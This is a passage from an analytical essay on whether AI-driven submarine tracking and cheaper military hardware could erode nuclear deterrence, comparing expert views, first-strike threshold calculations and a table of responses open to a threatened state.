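Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to keep their ability to retaliate because defenders would adapt. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that many countermeasures need no advanced AI, so a state that fell behind technologically could still protect its weapons. The attacker could also never fully rehearse its plan.

He does not find this very reassuring, because each side's precautions would frighten the other and some would make accidents more likely. Crews who drove mobile launchers faster to avoid being found would crash more often. Commanders who cut back their radio signals would be harder to reach, and delegating launch authority in advance would add other risks.

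A response can therefore work as intended and still leave everyone less safe. Suppose a state's yearly risk is 0.2% for a deliberate nuclear attack and 0.1% for an accidental nuclear war. If a new alert system halved the risk of deliberate attack but tripled the risk of accidental war, the total would rise from about 0.3% to 0.4%.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that defenders could keep up with a rival that had a large lead in AI. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he bases his argument on the cost-exchange ratio, the price of a weapon relative to the price of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the other side still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would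 shift to the side building interceptors.

Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, since much of the cost is office and engineering work. His figures for two American rocket companies suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too, because their prices include a lot of design and testing, but someone would still have to build and launch the hardware.

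Pimpale's longer scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading country attacks without warning in peacetime, while most of the enemy's submarines are in port and its mobile launchers are in their garrisons. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit then intercept the missiles that survive. He estimates that the interceptors would cost only about $20 billion, half of it for launching them.

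That estimate assumes cheaper engineering and much cheaper rockets. The same system would cost about $250 billion to $300 billion at the current launch price he gives and the cost of a similar American interceptor planned in the 1980s. It is designed to stop only ten missiles fired from one place in quick succession. By his reasoning, stopping 20 from one submarine would take twice as many interceptors.

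A superpower that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could afford even the higher price. The scenario is weaker on submarine tracking. Pimpale relies on satellites to detect submarines and uncrewed vehicles to follow them, and Sanchez and Stefanick give good reasons to doubt both. Pimpale also calls his analysis qualitative and does not address whether any leader would order the attack.

Winter-Levy's argument that defenders can adapt holds if jamming and decoys stay cheaper than the sensors they defeat. He notes that if the attacker's costs fell much faster than the defender's, adaptation could fail even if the defender responded sensibly at every step.

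Pimpale compares four responses for the state that is behind:

- **Slowing the rival's AI** has the most effect if the state acts before the gap grows, but the stronger measures could start a war.
- **Building more nuclear weapons** works at first, then becomes a losing trade as the rival's costs fall.
- **A treaty** would be best for both sides, although the terms would get worse for the weaker state each year.
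- **Doomsday weapons**, such as bombs that spread fallout from the owner's own territory, are a last resort because they would kill the owner's people first.

He suggests two ways to make a treaty more believable. The leading state could put older missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the weaker state if the leading state cheated. AI inspectors could also examine secret material and then have their memories erased. In principle, that would let an inspector test sonar software against a submarine's sound without giving either navy the other's secrets. Both navies would first have to trust the inspector's own software, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

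### When one side gets there first

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those states face a window of vulnerability, when their forces are exposed and their remedies are not ready.

Suppose a rival needs three years to build a tracking network, and the defender notices after one. If new submarines then take eight years to build, they arrive six years after the network starts working. If the rival only has to install new software on existing sensors, the gap could be nine years, because the network might already have been working for a year when the defender notices. Until the new submarines arrive, the defender would have only quicker measures, such as decoys or a higher alert level.

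The window would not necessarily lead to an attack. Winter-Levy notes that armed forces take much longer to adopt a technology than researchers take to invent it, especially when an error could start a nuclear war. For several years after 1945, the United States was the only nuclear power, and it did not use its bombs to disarm the Soviet Union. But that is only one case, and American leaders then did not face a rival that might soon be able to destroy their whole country.

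RAND's participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI first made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. They expected the risk to fall as the technology improved and people learned its limits. This fits early-warning software, which is less likely to prompt a mistaken launch as it becomes more reliable. It fits submarine tracking less well, because more reliable tracking makes a disarming strike more feasible, so the danger could keep growing until the defender's new forces were ready.

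Overconfidence could lead a state to think it has a better opportunity to attack than it does. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the risks states take with AI in nuclear forces depend partly on what they believe about its progress. Geist and Lohn warn that a system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does. Its owner might trust it enough to attack even though the enemy would still have submarines to retaliate with.

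### How many surviving weapons are enough

Experts also disagree about how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. Many academics think a few surviving weapons are enough, because no political aim is worth losing several cities. If they are right, an enemy that could destroy 90% of a large arsenal would gain very little.

Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They value the ability to destroy enemy weapons because it could save lives in a war and because it makes a state's threats more believable. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been American policy.

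Press describes a similar split between "optimists", who think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will deter most leaders, and "pessimists", who want deterrence to work against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. He and Keir Lieber have argued for years that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Press gives the example of two American warheads aimed at one Russian silo, which had about a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now.

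Attackers used to limit themselves to two missile warheads per target because one explosion could destroy or deflect the warheads that followed, but Press says greater accuracy has made this much less of a problem. If a third warhead were as effective as each of the first two, only about one silo in 100 would survive. An optimist might think the missile in that silo was still enough to deter an attack, but a pessimist would see the drop from 21 missiles to one as a crisis.

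Press also disagrees with RAND's Subversionists about whether states can fool the trackers. He expects AI to get better at finding patterns in noise as it trains on more data about submarines and launchers. But he notes that even experts who doubt this accept that the people operating nuclear forces will feel less secure. That insecurity could be enough to change what governments build.

The two theories lead to different predictions. If leaders think a few surviving submarines are enough to deter an attack, a threatened state can protect a handful of boats and leave its other forces unchanged. The tracking state gains little and might trade its advantage away. If leaders believe in damage limitation, even partial tracking is valuable. The tracking state will want to track more submarines, and the threatened state will want more warheads and the ability to launch them faster.

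According to Press, nearly all nuclear states have rejected the optimistic theory for their own forces. China was the exception for years, but it has since begun building a force more certain to survive. Yet governments seem cautious when the small arsenal belongs to another state. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. Part of the reason is that North Korea's conventional weapons threaten Seoul.

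Denis Healey, the former British defence secretary, thought American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Soviet Union but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. If leaders judge their own deterrents by the stricter standard, they will respond to trackable submarines more strongly than deterrence requires. Their rivals may not believe that the extra weapons are only for reassurance.

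### Whether equal exposure would be stable

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller suggests that transparency parity, in which every state's forces are exposed, might be stable. A state would gain little by building another missile, because its enemies could find that one too. She expects rivals to reach parity together because each will compete to stay at the forefront of sensors and AI.

Her forecast therefore depends on another possible response, in which the threatened state builds its own tracking system. This would give the state something to bargain with and a way to threaten the other side's fleet in return, though it would not hide the state's own submarines.

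Some states, above all Russia, might fail to keep up. Pimpale expects a lead in AI to grow as AI speeds up its own development. Gottemoeller suggests that Britain and France might work with the United States on sensors, which would help the alliance but could leave Russia further behind. She accepts that "risky asymmetries" may appear on the way to parity. One earlier asymmetry, the American advantage over Soviet submarines, lasted about two decades. Roberts expects much of the disruption from new technology to come from states getting it at different times.

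Suppose parity does arrive. Two rivals each have 400 warheads, and a first strike by either would leave the other with 20. In a crisis, a leader can strike first and suffer retaliation from 20 warheads, or wait and risk an attack with 400. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, striking first looks less harmful when

*p* × harm from 400 warheads > harm from 20 warheads

The threshold for striking first depends on how harm grows with the number of warheads. If harm grows in proportion, a leader would have a reason to strike first once *p* passed 5%. If the first warheads hit the largest cities and later ones add less harm, harm might grow with the square root of the number, and the threshold would be 22%. A leader who thought 20 warheads were as bad as 400 would never gain by striking first.

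| Enemy warheads left after a first strike | Threshold if harm is proportional | Threshold if harm grows with the square root | Threshold if any retaliation is equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 71% | None |
| 20 of 400 | 5% | 22% | None |
| 4 of 400 | 1% | 10% | None |

These thresholds are probably too low, because an enemy would use many of its 400 warheads on military targets instead of cities. They also leave out any moral objection to starting a nuclear war. But they show why the argument over damage limitation matters so much here.

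If only one state can track the other's submarines, only that state could hope to limit the damage by striking first. The exposed state might still fire early to avoid losing its weapons, but it could not disarm its enemy. If both can track, each has a reason to strike first, and each has more to fear because it knows the other does too. If both leaders would consider attacking once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 5%, a false report that raised their estimates from 3% to 6% would be enough to make both consider it.

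High alert could offset this. If half of the exposed warheads could be launched before the attack arrived, the attacked state could retaliate with about 210 of the 400 warheads instead of 20, and the proportional threshold would rise from 5% to over 50%. A deliberate attack would look much less attractive. But both states would depend on fallible warning systems, and a closely followed submarine might still be unable to fire in time.

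Geist and Lohn describe a more hopeful kind of transparency, in which better intelligence makes surprise attacks harder to prepare and lets states keep smaller arsenals. They say this would require every state to have equal access to intelligence, peaceful intentions and good reason to trust its systems. An equal ability to track submarines would meet only the first condition. The equal exposure Gottemoeller describes could therefore reduce the reward for building more missiles but still make a crisis more dangerous.

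### Comparing the responses

The table lists the main responses open to a state whose submarines became trackable. S marks an entry based on a study or historical record, and I marks an inference. All the likelihoods are inferences, because the workshops, review and scenarios did not estimate them. The likelihoods assume that a government has serious but incomplete evidence of tracking.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Reversibility | Expected likelihood (I) | Effect on crisis stability |
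|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower patrols, decoys and escorts | Days to months with existing equipment (I) | Low compared with new submarines (I) | Easy (I) | Very high | Mostly good, though fighting near a bastion could threaten missile boats (S) |
| New, quieter submarines | About eight years each in Russia (S) | More than $10 billion each in the United States (S) | Hard (I) | High if the threat grows slowly | Good if they can still hide (I) |
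| More warheads, silos or mobile launchers | Hours to load bombers, years to build new forces (S) | Up to more than $140 billion for new American silo missiles (S) | Easy for stored warheads, hard for new silos (I) | High in the United States, Russia and China, low in Britain | Mixed: more weapons survive, but rivals may build more too (I) |
| Launch on warning | Days with a warning system, years without one (I) | Low with a warning system (I) | Easy to change the orders, impossible to recall a missile (S) | High, especially after a sudden discovery | Bad: less time to catch a false alarm (S) |
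| Predelegation | Days to change orders, longer to change locks and codes (I) | Low (I) | Easy before a crisis (I) | Moderate | Bad: more people could start a war by mistake (S) |
| Fully automated retaliation | Years (I) | Moderate (I) | Easy to switch off in peacetime (I) | Low | Very bad if nobody can reject a false alarm (I) |
| Uncrewed or unusual delivery systems | More than a decade for Poseidon (S) | High (I) | Hard (I) | High in Russia, low elsewhere | Mixed: harder to intercept, but harder to control (S) |
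| Jamming or attacking sensors and satellites | Minutes to days with weapons already in place (I) | Low compared with new submarines (I) | Easy for jamming, impossible for destroyed satellites (S) | Low in peacetime, high in a severe crisis | Bad if it also disrupts missile warning (I) |
| Sabotaging a rival's AI | Months or more (I) | Low for hacking, very high if it starts a war (I) | Depends on the damage (I) | Moderate for hacking, low for bombing | Bad, especially if a missile strike looks nuclear (I) |
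| Building a tracking system | Years to decades (I) | Very high for an ocean-wide system (S) | Hard once rivals have responded (I) | High in the United States and China, lower elsewhere | Bad: both sides may gain a reason to strike first (I) |
| Limits on tracking or arsenals | Usually years (S) | Low in money, high in lost advantage (I) | Easy to leave (S) | Low at first, higher if both sides are exposed | Good if each side can check compliance (I) |
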